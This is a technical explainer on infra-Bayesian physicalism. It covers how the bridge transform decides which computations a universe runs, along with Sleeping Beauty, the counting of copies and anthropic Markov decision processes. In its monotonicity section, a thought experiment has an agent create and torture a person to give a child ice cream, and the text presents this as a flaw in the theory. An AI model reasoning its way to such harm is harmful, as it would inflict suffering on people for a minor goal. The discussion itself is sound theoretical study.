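# Anthropic reasoning and many-worlds quantum mechanics in infra-Bayesian physicalism

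## How the theory decides which computations a universe runs

Infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP) is a mathematical theory of belief and choice for an agent that is itself part of the world it reasons about. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, and Alexander Appel proposed it in late 2021, and Kosoy has since renamed it Formal Computational Realism. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), Kosoy describes it as "a formal theory of naturalized induction". Naturalized induction is the problem of learning about a world that has no fixed boundary between the learner and the rest. The theory's metaphysics is computationalism, which *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) describes as the view that whether something exists depends on whether the universe runs a particular computation, anywhere and in any way.

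The theory bears on two older subjects, anthropic reasoning and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Anthropic reasoning is inference from the fact that one exists and is in one situation rather than another. It becomes puzzling when the world may contain several copies of the reasoner. In the many-worlds interpretation, every outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of the world, so measurements routinely produce such copies. Both subjects raise the question of how an agent, given a description of the physical world, can tell where in it, if anywhere, it is.

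### Bridge rules

A physical theory does not by itself determine which computations a universe runs. Quantum field theory describes the values of fields, but a robot observes only the brightness of the pixels in its camera. Bridge rules are extra laws that translate field values into pixel brightness, and the robot's commands into movements of matter. The usual model of an ideal agent, which Kosoy and Appel call Cartesian, needs these rules. It splits the world into an agent and an environment, where the agent receives observations from the environment and acts on it. A hypothesis in this model has to predict observations, so the laws of physics count as a hypothesis only once bridge rules are added.

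In a 2022 interview, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy told Filan that this undermines Occam's razor. We prefer simple hypotheses because physics turned out to be simple, but physics plus the translation into what a camera sees is enormously complicated. In Kosoy's example, a towel thrown over the camera turns every pixel black. A Cartesian agent must take seriously the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds until all the pixels are black, and then the fine-structure constant (the number that sets the strength of electromagnetism) changes. "All pixels black" is a very short description in the agent's own terms, so this hypothesis is barely more complex than ordinary physics. A physicist would reject it at once because it makes the fundamental laws depend on one camera. Kosoy adds that a Cartesian agent can't use evolution or cosmology to explain why it exists, because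 it takes its own existence as given.

One can object that bridge rules add little complexity. Perhaps a thousand bits suffice to pick out the computer and say how to read its pixels, and an ideal learner recovers from a handicap of that size after a limited number of wrong predictions. Kosoy and Appel reply that complexity handicaps realistic learners much more. In a game where the agent must type an n-digit password and is told only "right" or "wrong", the password takes only n digits to write down, but finding it takes time exponential in n. The towel example seems to me the harder case for the objector, because data gathered with the camera uncovered cannot count against a rule about what happens when someone covers it.

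Hypotheses in IBP therefore describe the world without any agent's viewpoint built in, and the agent searches that described world for its own program.

### Beliefs without a single probability

A Bayesian agent holds one probability distribution. Infra-Bayesianism, the earlier theory on which IBP rests, allows Knightian uncertainty, in which the agent keeps a set of candidate distributions instead of choosing one. Kosoy and Filan discuss an agent that sees one bit a day and has a good theory of the bits on even days but none for odd days. A Bayesian agent must still assign probabilities to the odd bits, perhaps by treating them as fair coin flips. If those bits follow a pattern that none of its hypotheses matches, the agent may fail to settle on the truth even about the even days. An infra-Bayesian agent can keep its theory of the even days without committing to any one distribution for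 the odd days.

For each policy (a rule that gives an action for every history of observations and actions), the agent finds the highest expected loss under any candidate in the set. It then chooses the policy for which this loss is lowest. Suppose the chance of rain is between 0.2 and 0.6, carrying an umbrella is a loss of 5, and getting soaked is a loss of 10. Going without an umbrella has an expected loss of up to 6, so the agent carries one. If the agent instead averaged the candidates to 0.4, going without would have an expected loss of 4, and it would leave the umbrella behind.

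IBP uses a slightly looser object than a set of probability distributions. A contribution on a finite set X is a function θ that gives each element of X a non-negative number, the total being at most 1. An ultracontribution Θ is a non-empty set of contributions that is closed, convex (it contains every mixture of its members) and downward closed (along with any member, it contains every contribution that is nowhere larger). The expected loss for a loss function f is

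Θ(f) = max over θ in Θ of Σₓ θ(x) f(x).

If f is 1 on some event and 0 elsewhere, Θ(f) is the event's ultraprobability, the highest probability that any member of the set gives it. Allowing totals below 1 lets the agent suppose something without rescaling. To suppose that a program outputs 0, it keeps only the members that put no mass on any other output. A duality theorem recalled in *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives a reason for the remaining conditions. The sets that satisfy all the conditions correspond one to one to the ways of assigning worst-case expected losses that are convex, monotone and homogeneous.

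### One belief about physics and computation

A hypothesis in IBP uses two sets, Φ and Γ. Φ contains the possible physical states, each best understood as a complete history of the world. Φ may differ between hypotheses, so one may describe particles and another fields. Γ contains the computational universes, each of which assigns an output to every program. For a program that computes 7×9, some assign 63 and others 42. Most elements of Γ get arithmetic wrong, but they are included because an agent with limited computing power doesn't know every program's output. Programs that never halt are also assigned outputs, which is harmless because no physical event could contradict them.

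A hypothesis is then an ultracontribution Θ over pairs from Γ and Φ, which is a joint belief about both. Only the links between the two matter here. For example, someone who types a sum into a calculator may not know the answer or which digits will light up, but knows that the digits will match the answer.

### The bridge transform

The universe runs a program if the physical world would have been different had the program's output been different. Kosoy explained this to Filan as a comparison between the physical world that the hypothesis predicts if the program outputs 0 and the one it predicts if the program outputs 1. If the two predictions never overlap, the universe certainly runs the program. If they coincide, nothing shows that it does. Partial overlap falls between these two cases.

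To make this exact, Kosoy and Appel add a third variable, α, the subset of Γ containing the computational universes that the physical facts leave open. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* illustrates it with multiplication. If 7×9 is 63 in every universe in α, the physical world runs that computation, and the theory calls the computation "instantiated". If the answer is 16 in one universe in α and 42 in another, nothing physical can depend on the answer, so nobody has entered 7×9 into a working calculator or laid out 63 objects in a seven-by-nine grid. There are also cases in between. For example, a lamp that lights whenever two programs give the same output can show that the outputs match without determining what either output is.

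The bridge transform, written Br(Θ), turns the belief about Γ and Φ into a belief about Γ, α and Φ. Definition 1.1 admits a contribution θ to Br(Θ) if and only if it meets two conditions:

- supp θ ⊆ el_Γ × Φ
- for every map s: Γ → Γ, pr χ (s × id)∗ θ ∈ Θ

Here supp θ is the set of triples to which θ gives positive mass, and el_Γ is the set of pairs (y, α) in which y belongs to α. The upper line requires the true computational universe y to be in α, the set of computational universes that physics leaves open. The lower line applies to any map s that replaces computational universes with others. The operation (s × id)∗ moves the mass from y to s(y) and leaves α and the physical state unchanged. Then χ deletes the mass wherever s(y) falls outside α, and pr forgets α. The result must be a member of the original belief Θ. This means that swapping the outputs of programs, within the limits of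 what physics reveals, never produces a combination that the hypothesis excluded.

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism proofs part I* proves that Br(Θ) always exists and that forgetting α gives back exactly Θ, so the transform leaves the original belief unchanged while adding information about which computations run. It is less certain that the definition is the right one. Kosoy and Appel justify it mostly by its good mathematical behaviour. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* expresses doubt about using every map s, because an element of Γ has internal structure (it specifies what each program outputs) that an arbitrary map ignores.

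### A worked case

Proposition 2.6 covers the smallest interesting case, in which a single program has two possible outputs, there is complete Knightian uncertainty about which is correct, and each output has a known distribution over physical states. The proposition is Kosoy and Appel's, but the lamp and the numbers below are an added illustration.

| | Lamp lit | Lamp dark |
| --- | --- | --- |
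| If the output is 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| If the output is 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, which here is (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5. According to the proposition, the ultraprobability that the universe does not run the program is 1 minus that distance, which is also 0.5.

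This follows from the definition, in which "not run" means α = {0, 1}, with both outputs left open. Suppose θ put the whole top row there, with output 0 and mass 0.7 on the lit lamp and 0.3 on the dark one. The map that changes every output to 1 would delete nothing, because 1 belongs to α, so the result would give mass 0.7 to "output 1, lamp lit". The hypothesis allows at most 0.2 there, so this θ fails. In general, the mass on "not run" cannot exceed either row's value for the same lamp state, which caps it at 0.2 for the lit lamp and 0.3 for the dark one, or 0.5 in total. One contribution that reaches the cap puts those two amounts on α = {0, 1} and the other 0.5, all with output 0 and the lamp lit, on α = {0}. The map to output 1 deletes the mass on α = {0}, and the rest fits within the second row.

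The same numbers would result if a fair coin decided how the lamp is wired. On heads, the lamp ignores the program and lights with probability 0.4. On tails, it shows the output exactly, lit for 0 and dark for 1. The lamp then lights with probability 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7 when the output is 0 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 when it is 1, matching both rows of the table, and the program matters to the lamp half the time. By Proposition 2.5, a pair of distributions can always be split this way, and no split gives the program a smaller share than the total variation distance.

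An agent with several hypotheses has to apply the transform to each before mixing them. Suppose the lamp is lit exactly when the output is 0 under one hypothesis, and exactly when it is 1 under another. Under either hypothesis, the output can be inferred from the lamp. In an equal mixture of the two, the lamp lights with probability 0.5 whatever the output, so the universe no longer seems to run the program. Kosoy and Appel therefore transform each hypothesis separately, drop Φ, and then weight the results by the agent's prior.

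### How an agent finds itself

The agent is also a program, which takes a history as input and returns an action. Since a program can be written to have access to its own source code, the agent can ask whether the universe runs the agent's program. In the example Kosoy gave Filan, the agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It considers its own program with the input "red room" and two possible outputs, raising the left hand and raising the right. If the hypothesis predicts different physical worlds for the two outputs, the universe runs the agent on that input, which is what Kosoy means by predicting that the agent will see a red room. If the two worlds are the same, the hypothesis does not establish that the agent ever sees one.

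This replaces hand-written bridge rules, so nobody has to tell the agent which piece of matter is its camera. Evidence works the same way. After seeing a red room, the agent focuses on hypotheses in which the universe runs its program with that input, because its next action makes no difference under the others. It can also ignore any hypothesis in which the universe never runs it, so theories that explain its existence gain influence over its choices. The towel example becomes less of a problem too, because a law of physics that changes when one particular camera goes dark would have to include a full description of the camera or the agent's program.

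Kosoy and Appel check the theory with a theorem. They restate an ordinary Cartesian environment as a physicalist hypothesis with complete Knightian uncertainty about the agent's policy, then apply the transform. The agent's program runs on the histories that actually occur, and each policy gets the same expected loss as before. The result requires that the environment not simulate the agent on histories that never happen. If it does, a selfish agent in IBP counts the simulated experience as its own, and the Cartesian and physicalist accounts differ.

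### Why ordinary probability will not do

Kosoy maintains that the construction needs Knightian uncertainty, because with ordinary probabilities all programs would more or less always count as running. To illustrate with an example that is not Kosoy's, suppose the lamp's wire is cut, so that the lamp lights with probability 0.4 whatever the program outputs. If the agent has Knightian uncertainty about the output, the distance is 0 and all the mass can be on "not run", which is the desired result.

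Now suppose the agent gives each output probability 0.5. For a member of Br(Θ), let m be the mass on α = {0, 1}, and let m₀ and m₁ be the masses on {0} and {1}. The map that sends every output to 0 preserves m and m₀, and the belief gives output 0 a probability of 0.5, so m + m₀ ≤ 0.5. Similarly, the map to 1 gives m + m₁ ≤ 0.5. Adding these inequalities gives 2m + m₀ + m₁ ≤ 1. In any member that is a full probability distribution, m + m₀ + m₁ = 1, so m = 0 and the program counts as running even though nothing connects it to the lamp. The "more or less" is needed because members with less than full mass can still put up to 0.5 on "not run". If the agent is certain of the output, m = 0 in those members too.

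An agent also needs Knightian uncertainty about its own future actions to compare them meaningfully. To evaluate raising the right hand, it keeps only the measures in its belief that assign no mass to raising the left. If it already assigns probability 1 to raising the left hand, only the measure that is zero everywhere remains. That measure has an expected loss of 0, which no real option can beat.

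Whatever a hypothesis treats as certain about computations automatically counts as something physics reveals, so which computations the universe runs seems to depend on what the agent happens to know. Kosoy and Appel raise this philosophical difficulty. They tentatively answer that the agent is a physical thing, so once it has learned a fact, the world does contain a record of it, but they have no theorem showing this.

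### Why the theory never rules a program out

In the lamp example, the ultraprobability that the program does not run is 0.5. The ultraprobability that it does run is 1, and it would be 1 for any other numbers in the table. This is because the whole top row can be put on α = {0}. Every map that changes the output to 1 then deletes all the mass, so the test cannot fail. The chance that the universe runs the program is therefore between 0.5 and 1. If the rows did not overlap, the lower bound would also be 1, and the program would certainly run under the theory.

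Kosoy and Appel wanted the theory to work this way because any description of the world may leave something out. Suppose a closer look reveals a needle behind the lamp that always points to the program's output. The physical states are now pairs of lamp and needle, the distributions for the two outputs share no state, and the ultraprobability of "not run" drops from 0.5 to 0. Under a general rule called refinement, moving to a more detailed description can only narrow the belief about what runs (Proposition 2.10). If the theory had concluded from the lamp alone that the program was not running, finding the needle would have shown that conclusion to be wrong. Detail that depends on computations only through the coarser state, such as the warmth of a lit bulb, leaves the belief unchanged (Proposition 2.11).

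A drawback of the theory is the monotonicity principle, which requires that an agent's loss never rise when the universe runs more computations. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* avoids this requirement with a second, "conservative" bridge transform. Roughly, this transform keeps only those members of Br(Θ) whose sets α are as large as the test permits, and then restores the closure conditions, so it can imply that a program is not running. But it gives up a form of refinement, because making a belief more precise can introduce new possibilities. For example, with two computational universes, 1 and 2, and a single physical state, an agent that knows nothing about the computations concludes confidently that physics reveals nothing about them. If the agent is told that universe 1 is the correct one, it concludes that α = {1}, which its vaguer belief had excluded. Kosoy and Appel considered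 a similar change in 2021 and expected it to damage an agent's ability to learn, but nobody has yet proved that it does.

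## Copies, Sleeping Beauty and the value of existing

An agent that searches the world for its own program may find it running in more than one place. Philosophers usually study this situation through the Sleeping Beauty problem. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (Barlow, 2025) treats the problem as a toy model of inference in cosmology. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and the experimenters toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday whatever the result, and that evening they give her a drug that erases her memory of the day. If the coin landed tails, they wake her again on Tuesday. The problem is to decide what probability she should give to heads when she wakes.

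Halfers answer 1/2, because Beauty already knew that she would wake, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking. Thirders answer 1/3, based on an argument by the philosopher Adam Elga. If Beauty learned that it was Monday, she should think heads and tails equally likely, since the experimenters could just as well toss the coin on Monday evening. If she learned that the coin landed tails, she should think Monday and Tuesday equally likely. So heads-Monday, tails-Monday and tails-Tuesday each have probability 1/3, and only the first is heads.

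Nick Bostrom's two rules for reasoning about one's own existence lead to the two answers to the Sleeping Beauty problem. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from the observers who actually exist, which gives 1/2. Under the self-indication assumption, you also weight each possible world by the number of observers in it, which gives 1/3. Both rules require counting observers, and Kosoy denies that identical observers can be counted.

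### Thick wires and duplicated bytes

Filan asked Kosoy whether a universe with ten copies of a person should get more weight than a universe with one. Kosoy said it should not, and that the number of copies isn't well defined: "Either I exist or I don't exist". Copies are distinct only if their histories differ. If a universe runs the agent on both the input "red room" and the input "green room", there are two copies in that sense, but there is no further fact about how many copies see red.

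Kosoy's argument starts from an apparently clear case and changes it a little at a time:

1. A server runs an AI, and a second server in another room runs the same program on the same input. Suppose that this makes two copies.
2. Moving the servers next to each other should not change the number.
3. Now replace them with one computer that computes every byte twice, as a guard against errors from cosmic rays. Much the same operations take place in much the same space, so it is hard to say why the number should drop to one.
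4. Yet most people would call this a single computer running a single AI. Thicker wires raise the same problem, since they only push more electrons through the same computation.
5. No principled boundary separates two copies from one, so nothing important can depend on the number.

The fourth step is sharper if the machine's wires are so thick that someone could slice the whole machine lengthwise into two working machines. If there are two minds after the cut, it is unclear why there was only one before, when the same matter was doing the same thing.

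The inference to the last step is the weakest. Nobody can say how many grains make a heap, but a heap still has more sand than a grain. Similarly, an opponent could accept that the number of copies is vague in odd cases and still insist that a thousand servers on a thousand planets count as more than one copy.

Another option is to replace whole-number counts with a continuous measure of existence. In the style of Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, one could consider every program that generates a universe, give shorter programs more weight, and add up the rate at which a given experience occurs in each universe. That seems coherent, so the argument from thick wires does not show that every measure of existence is nonsense. But the rate at which an experience occurs inside one universe still has to be defined, and the duplicated bytes cause the same problem there. If the measure increases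 with the amount of matter, a mind on thick wires exists more than the same mind on thin ones.

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* avoids the question by representing what physics reveals as α, the set of computational universes not yet ruled out. A second server that displays the same output as the first rules out no more of them, so α stays the same. Kosoy allows one indirect exception, where an agent cares about a larger computation, such as a whole society, that includes both copies.

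*When is a mind me*, an essay on teleporters and uploaded minds, makes a related argument. Nothing in a brain marks it as an original or a duplicate, so until a traveller leaves the arrival room, their brain is in the same state whether or not the teleporter worked. This supports Kosoy's view that copies with the same history have the same evidence. Thirders also accept that view, but they disagree with Kosoy about whether a world with more such copies deserves more weight, and the contents of a brain can't settle that question.

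### Sleeping Beauty without a count

The application to Sleeping Beauty below is derived from Kosoy and Appel's definitions, but it is not their own claim. An agent in IBP chooses its policy in advance, so strictly speaking it has no probability for heads when it wakes. Here, "the probability of heads" means the proportion of heads cases among all the cases, weighted by probability, in which the universe runs the agent on the history in question.

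Let Beauty be a program whose input is "woken", and let the physical state be a record of the coin and of what she does at each waking. The record contains one action if the coin lands heads and the same action twice if it lands tails, because the same program gives the same output for the same input. Kosoy and Appel's Proposition 4.1 covers hypotheses of this kind, in which a record fits some policies and not others. For these hypotheses, α is the set of all policies that fit the record. If Beauty raises her left hand, α contains every policy of raising the left hand on waking, whether the coin landed heads or tails. The universe runs the same computation either way, so heads has probability 1/2.

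Suppose the experimenters then tell her it is Monday. The universe runs her on "woken, then told Monday" whichever way the coin lands, so the answer is again 1/2. Philosophers call giving heads 1/2 both before and after this news the double-halfer position, and it has a known difficulty. Barlow shows that, by the ordinary rules of conditional probability, a double-halfer must have been certain that it was Monday before being told. Halfers who accept that it might be Tuesday must give heads 2/3 once they learn it is Monday, even if nobody has tossed the coin yet. David Lewis accepted this, but few others have. IBP avoids the difficulty because it assigns no probability to "today is Monday". On tails the universe runs Beauty on both days, so "the universe runs her on Monday" and "the universe runs her on Tuesday" can both be true.

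The answer changes if the wakings differ. Suppose that on heads the experimenters choose a red or a green room at random, and on tails they use each colour once. The universe then runs Beauty on "red room" with probability 1/2 on heads and probability 1 on tails. The share of heads among the cases with red is

(½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × 1) = 1/3.

By symmetry, the answer for green is also 1/3. Beauty gives heads probability 1/2 with her eyes shut and 1/3 once she opens them, whatever colour she sees. This is possible because both colours occur on tails. With ordinary conditional probabilities, the probability with her eyes shut would have to be an average of the values after red and after green, so it would also be 1/3.

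Starting from different ideas, the statistician Radford Neal proposed a similar method, which is to condition on everything one knows, including every detail of memory and perception, except for facts about which observer one is. Suppose that each waking comes with one of k equally likely details, such as a pattern of noise from the street, and that the details on the two days are independent. A given detail occurs at least once with probability 1/k on heads and 2/k − 1/k² on tails, so the probability of heads given that detail is 1/(3 − 1/k). This is 1/2 when k is 1, 2/5 when k is 2, and nearly 1/3 when k is large. A human Beauty has a great many details to notice, so on this reading of IBP her answer should be very close to the thirders' 1/3. It would be 1/2 only if the experimenters controlled every sight and sound.

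The size of the difference does not affect the result. If Beauty sees a dot in the centre of her view on Monday and slightly to the right on Tuesday, there are two computations, just as there are with a red room and a green room. In IBP the observations come from a finite list, so one computation becomes two where the agent's senses begin to register a different item. Kosoy's argument against counting copies relied on there being no sharp boundary between two copies and one, but IBP needs a sharp boundary between the same history and a different one, which a physical brain may not have.

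### Evidence in a large universe

Barlow objects to any method that replaces "I see red" with "somebody sees red". The second statement is weaker, so conditioning on it discards evidence. He proves that the two statements give thirders the same answer when no two observers can see the same colour, which is why both methods give 1/3 for the coloured rooms. The answers can differ greatly when many observers share an experience.

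Barlow's example comes from the physicists Hartle and Srednicki. A universe goes through 1,000 cycles, and observers exist in nearly all of them. Under one theory every cycle is red, and under another one cycle is red and 999 are blue. The theories start out equally likely, and we see red. Hartle and Srednicki update on the fact that someone sees red, which is almost certain under both theories, so the mostly blue theory keeps a probability of about 1/2. Barlow gets 1/1001, which he calls natural and unsurprising.

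If all the observers who see red have identical histories, IBP agrees with Hartle and Srednicki, which seems a serious drawback. But the result depends on how detailed the observers' memories are, as it did for Beauty. Suppose that every cycle contains one observer, who has one of 1,000 equally likely sets of memories. The chance that a particular set occurs together with red is 0.001 if one cycle is red and about 0.63 if all of them are. The probability of the mostly blue theory then falls to about 0.0016, not far from Barlow's figure. So observations stop favoring one theory over another only in a universe large enough to run nearly every history somewhere. Kosoy and Appel expect such hypotheses to have little influence on an agent, because if everything happens whatever the agent does, its choice of policy barely affects its loss.

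The same reasoning partly supports Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher", who is sure without any astronomical evidence that the universe is huge, because a huge universe has more observers. In IBP, a universe with ten identical copies of the philosopher gets no more weight than a universe with one. A larger universe does gain weight if it is more likely to run the philosopher's exact history at least once, but once that is certain, extra size adds no more weight.

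### What Beauty should bet

Armstrong, who developed Anthropic Decision Theory, argues that a few principles settle the variants of Sleeping Beauty once the decision problem is fully specified. IBP fits that view well because its agents choose policies by their losses.

Suppose that at each waking Beauty may accept a bet that pays x if the coin landed heads and costs 1 if it landed tails. The loss in IBP can depend only on computations, so the money has to affect what some program does or experiences. Suppose, then, that the experimenters show her the total at the end. If she always accepts, she sees a gain of x on heads and a loss of 2 on tails, for an average of (x − 2)/2, so she should accept when x is more than 2. If the experimenters settle only one of the two bets when the coin lands tails, the average is (x − 1)/2, and she should accept when x is more than 1.

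These thresholds are the same for identical wakings and for coloured rooms, although the probability of heads is 1/2 in one version and 1/3 in the other, so seeing the colour of her room doesn't change any of these bets. Any agent that chose its policy on Sunday to minimise its average loss would have the same thresholds, so they are not specific to IBP.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism gives a more distinctive answer when the stakes are pleasure and pain that Beauty feels immediately and then forgets. If her wakings are identical, the pain on tails occurs on both days but counts once, because it is the same computation. She should therefore accept the bet when x is more than 1, while a thirder who adds up the pains would want more than 2. This answer is right only if suffering the same thing twice, with no memory of the first time, is no worse than suffering it once.

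### The best-off copy

If the copies have different histories, the agent needs a rule for combining their fortunes. Kosoy and Appel's Definition 3.1 gives one for a selfish agent, meaning one that cares only about its own experiences:

L_phys(y, α) = min over ha in X of max over d extending ha of L(d)

Here L(d) is the ordinary loss of a complete life d, ha is a history together with the action the agent takes on it, and X is the set of such histories that the universe actually runs. The maximum gives each life that stops early the loss of its worst possible continuation. The minimum then selects the copy with the lowest resulting loss.

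Suppose one copy has a complete life with a loss of 3 and another has a complete life with a loss of 8. The agent's loss is 3, the lower of the two. Adding a third copy in agony, with a loss of 100, would leave it at 3, and adding a third copy with a loss of 1 would lower it to 1. An extra copy can never raise the loss. Death, however, is as bad as the worst life that could have followed.

This rule has a strange effect on Beauty's bets in the coloured rooms (again a derivation, not Kosoy and Appel's example). Suppose the payoffs are immediate, and she accepts in red rooms and refuses in green ones. On heads she wins x half the time and otherwise gets nothing. On tails the copy in the red room loses 1, but the copy in the green room loses nothing and is the best off, so the agent's loss is 0. The policy gains x/4 on average, which is positive for any x above zero. Accepting in both rooms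 gains (x − 1)/2, which is better only when x is more than 2. When x is less than 2, a selfish agent of this kind therefore lets one copy take the bet, even a terrible one, because the other copy refuses it.

Kosoy and Appel concede that the definition is somewhat arbitrary. Kosoy has said they could instead have added up contributions from different programs, but preferred the minimum because it seemed less extreme. They have much less freedom to change the monotonicity principle, which forbids any loss that rises as more computations run.

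### Why more can never be worse

Kosoy illustrates the principle with an agent that has no memory and only two possible experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. The universe may run the agent on both, on one or on neither. The loss for neither must be at least as high as the loss for either one alone, which must be at least as high as the loss for both. The agent's preferences are otherwise unrestricted.

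An agent that hates red rooms does not fit these limits. Suppose it wants its loss to start at 1, rise by 1 if it sees red and fall by 1 if it sees green (the numbers are added for illustration). It can write down that loss, but it judges every option by the worst case, and the theory always allows for more computations to be running than the agent knows of. By Kosoy and Appel's Proposition 3.1, it will behave as if each situation had the highest loss found in that situation or in any situation where the universe runs more computations.

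| What the universe runs | Loss the agent wants | Loss it acts on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 1 | 2 |
| Red only | 2 | 2 |
| Green only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the right-hand column, the loss is 2 without green and 1 with it, whether or not the agent sees red. The agent's hatred of red no longer affects its behaviour, because it assumes the worst about red in any case. Kosoy told Filan that, for all such an agent knows, some level of reality beneath quantum fields encodes a great many suffering people.

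It follows that the destruction of everything is always the worst outcome, and that adding a separate world can never make things worse, however miserable its inhabitants are. Most people disagree, because they can imagine lives worse than no life and worlds that would be better empty. Kosoy calls the principle the weirdest and most controversial part of the framework.

### Replies and a repair

Kosoy and Appel give four possible responses, roughly in order of plausibility. They favor the idea that human beings are not perfect physicalists. Natural selection did not require this of us, and people took many centuries to stop thinking of minds as metaphysically special. We may need a separate theory of Cartesian agents living in a physicalist universe, perhaps with an account of which of several copies "I" will turn out to be. This would explain why people violate the principle without showing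 that they are wrong to do so, and it brings back the question about copies that IBP was meant to remove.

Their second suggestion is that the formalism is mistaken. A third is that preferring death need not violate the principle, because nobody can be certain what death is like. An agent has never died before, so a reasonable one gives some probability to an afterlife, which makes death look better than the worst possible life. But someone who would rather die than endure torture usually expects and wants there to be nothing afterwards. The last option is to accept and endorse the consequences.

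Marcus Ogren developed a version of the second response in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, published in April 2025. With its conservative bridge transform, the agent in the table could be confident that it sees no red room, and could give something up to keep it that way. This requires accepting the weaker form of refinement. An agent might be sure that no hidden suffering exists, then learn a finer detail about physics and have to take the possibility seriously again. This reversal cannot happen in Kosoy and Appel's original theory, because the agent never rules out the suffering.

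Monotonicity is also closely connected to the irrelevance of copies, as a simpler argument shows without the bridge transform. Suppose an agent can give a child an ice cream by creating a new person and torturing them for a hundred years. The agent assumes the worst about whatever it has not observed, so it assumes that there are already countless copies of this torture inside quarks. If copies add little or nothing, one more does almost no harm. The agent doesn't assume that there are copies of the ice cream inside quarks, because that would make the world better, so the ice cream still adds value. The agent therefore creates and tortures the person to give the child the ice cream.

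Kosoy replies that this follows only if the agent's Knightian uncertainty allows anything to be running somewhere. IBP does allow that, so that it behaves well when descriptions become more detailed. Kosoy and Appel also doubt that the principle would do much harm in practice, because a monotonic agent acting on someone's behalf would usually have no reason to create misery. It would go wrong mainly if every available future were worse than destruction, or if it created several separate worlds and some of them were bad. The ice cream case is a problem for that defence, because the suffering in it is a means to something the agent wants.

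One could block the argument by counting every identical torture in full. IBP allows this only if the tortures all belong to some larger computation that the agent cares about, since a loss in IBP depends only on which computations the universe runs and what they output.

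## Learning when minds are copied or their memories are false

If extra copies of a mind carry extra weight, people might be able to change what they will experience by copying themselves at the right moment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, described such a scheme in *The Anthropic Trilemma* (2009). You are a computer program with a lottery ticket that has a one-in-a-billion chance of winning. The draw is quantum, so every ticket wins in some branch of the world. You suspend yourself before the draw. If your ticket wins, your computer wakes a trillion copies of you for ten seconds, long enough to see the result, and then merges them into one. If your ticket loses, the computer wakes a single copy. Nearly all the copies that wake see a win, so it seems you should expect to win.

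Yudkowsky considers five responses and finds none satisfactory. You could accept that copying gives you this power. You could follow Bostrom's suggestion and expect to have won after five seconds but to have lost after fifteen. However, anyone who has won at five seconds will still have won at fifteen, so these probabilities don't combine in the normal way. You could deny that anyone has a personal future to anticipate. You could deny that extra copies add weight, as Kosoy later did. Or you could point out that quantum branches avoid the problem, because splitting and merging them leaves their total weight unchanged. It is unclear, though, what similar rule could govern copies of a program.

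Kosoy replied in a short online post on 2 October 2020, more than a year before IBP appeared. The reply uses infra-Bayesian learning, with its Knightian uncertainty, but not the bridge transform. It also allows counting copies.

### Robots that multiply

In a Markov decision process, a standard model of learning, the next state of the world depends only on the current state and the agent's action. Kosoy's anthropic Markov decision process lets one robot become several. It has a finite set of actions A, a finite set of states S, and a rule

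T: A × S → Δ(ℕ^S)

which gives, for each action and state, a probability distribution over how many robots in each state come next. Every robot remembers its own history. Kosoy asks what a robot picked at random from a late population will have learned from its memories.

The first example has two states and no choice of action. A robot in s0 becomes a robot in s1. A robot in s1 becomes two robots, one in s0 and one in s1. If we start with one robot in s0, the population grows as follows (Kosoy gives the first two rows, and the rest follow from the same rules).

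| Step | Robots | Robots whose memory begins s0 s1 s1 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 3/5 |
| 5 | 8 | 5 | 5/8 |

A robot in s1 leaves more descendants than a robot in s0, so the share of robots that remember seeing s1 at step 2 grows between steps 2 and 3. An ordinary hypothesis gives one fixed probability to seeing s1 at step 2, so it cannot fit both the robots alive at step 2 and those alive at step 3.

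Kosoy first offered this as a case that no ordinary hypothesis could describe, then corrected the claim. The shares settle down, and a formula gives their limit. Let M(t | s) be the expected number of robots in state t that come from one robot in state s. If every state can eventually lead to every other, the Perron–Frobenius theorem gives M a leading eigenvector η, unique up to scale, whose entry η_t measures how many descendants a robot in state t leaves in the long run. The subjective probability of moving from s to t is then

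P(t | s) = M(t | s) η_t / Σᵤ M(u | s) η_u.

In the example, η is 1 for s0 and about 1.618 (the golden ratio) for s1. A robot in s1 should therefore expect to see s1 next with probability 1.618/2.618, or about 0.618. Similar mathematics is used to study growing populations. *Critical multitype branching* (2025) traces individuals' ancestors backwards and finds that the long-run mix of ancestral types depends on the leading eigenvectors of the same kind of matrix.

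### When later actions change earlier odds

The correction works for a finite number of states when the robots have no choices to make. Kosoy's second example has two states and three actions:

- Action a turns a robot in s0 into two robots in s0, and leaves a robot in s1 as it is.
- Action b turns a robot in s1 into two robots in s1, and leaves a robot in s0 as it is.
- Action c makes no copies. It puts the robot in s0 or s1 with probability 1/2 each.

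In a large population that repeats the actions c, a, c, a, half of the robots are in s0 after c, and action a then doubles that half. Two thirds of the robots now remember that s0 followed c. If the population repeats c, b, c, b instead, the figure is one third. The subjective odds of c's outcomes therefore depend on what the robots do afterwards.

In an ordinary environment, what an agent sees now cannot depend on what it will do later. Kosoy compares the robots' situation to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has arranged the agent's surroundings according to a forecast of its choice. Infra-Bayesian theory already had a way to represent such predictors, and Kosoy's solution adapts it:

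1. An adversary picks a time n and guesses the policy that the robots follow until then.
2. A simulation runs the whole population under that policy up to time n.
3. The simulation picks one robot at random from the population and reads off its history.
4. The real agent receives the observations in that history, one after another.
5. If the agent ever departs from the guessed policy, it receives the maximum reward, 1, from then on. It also receives this reward after time n.

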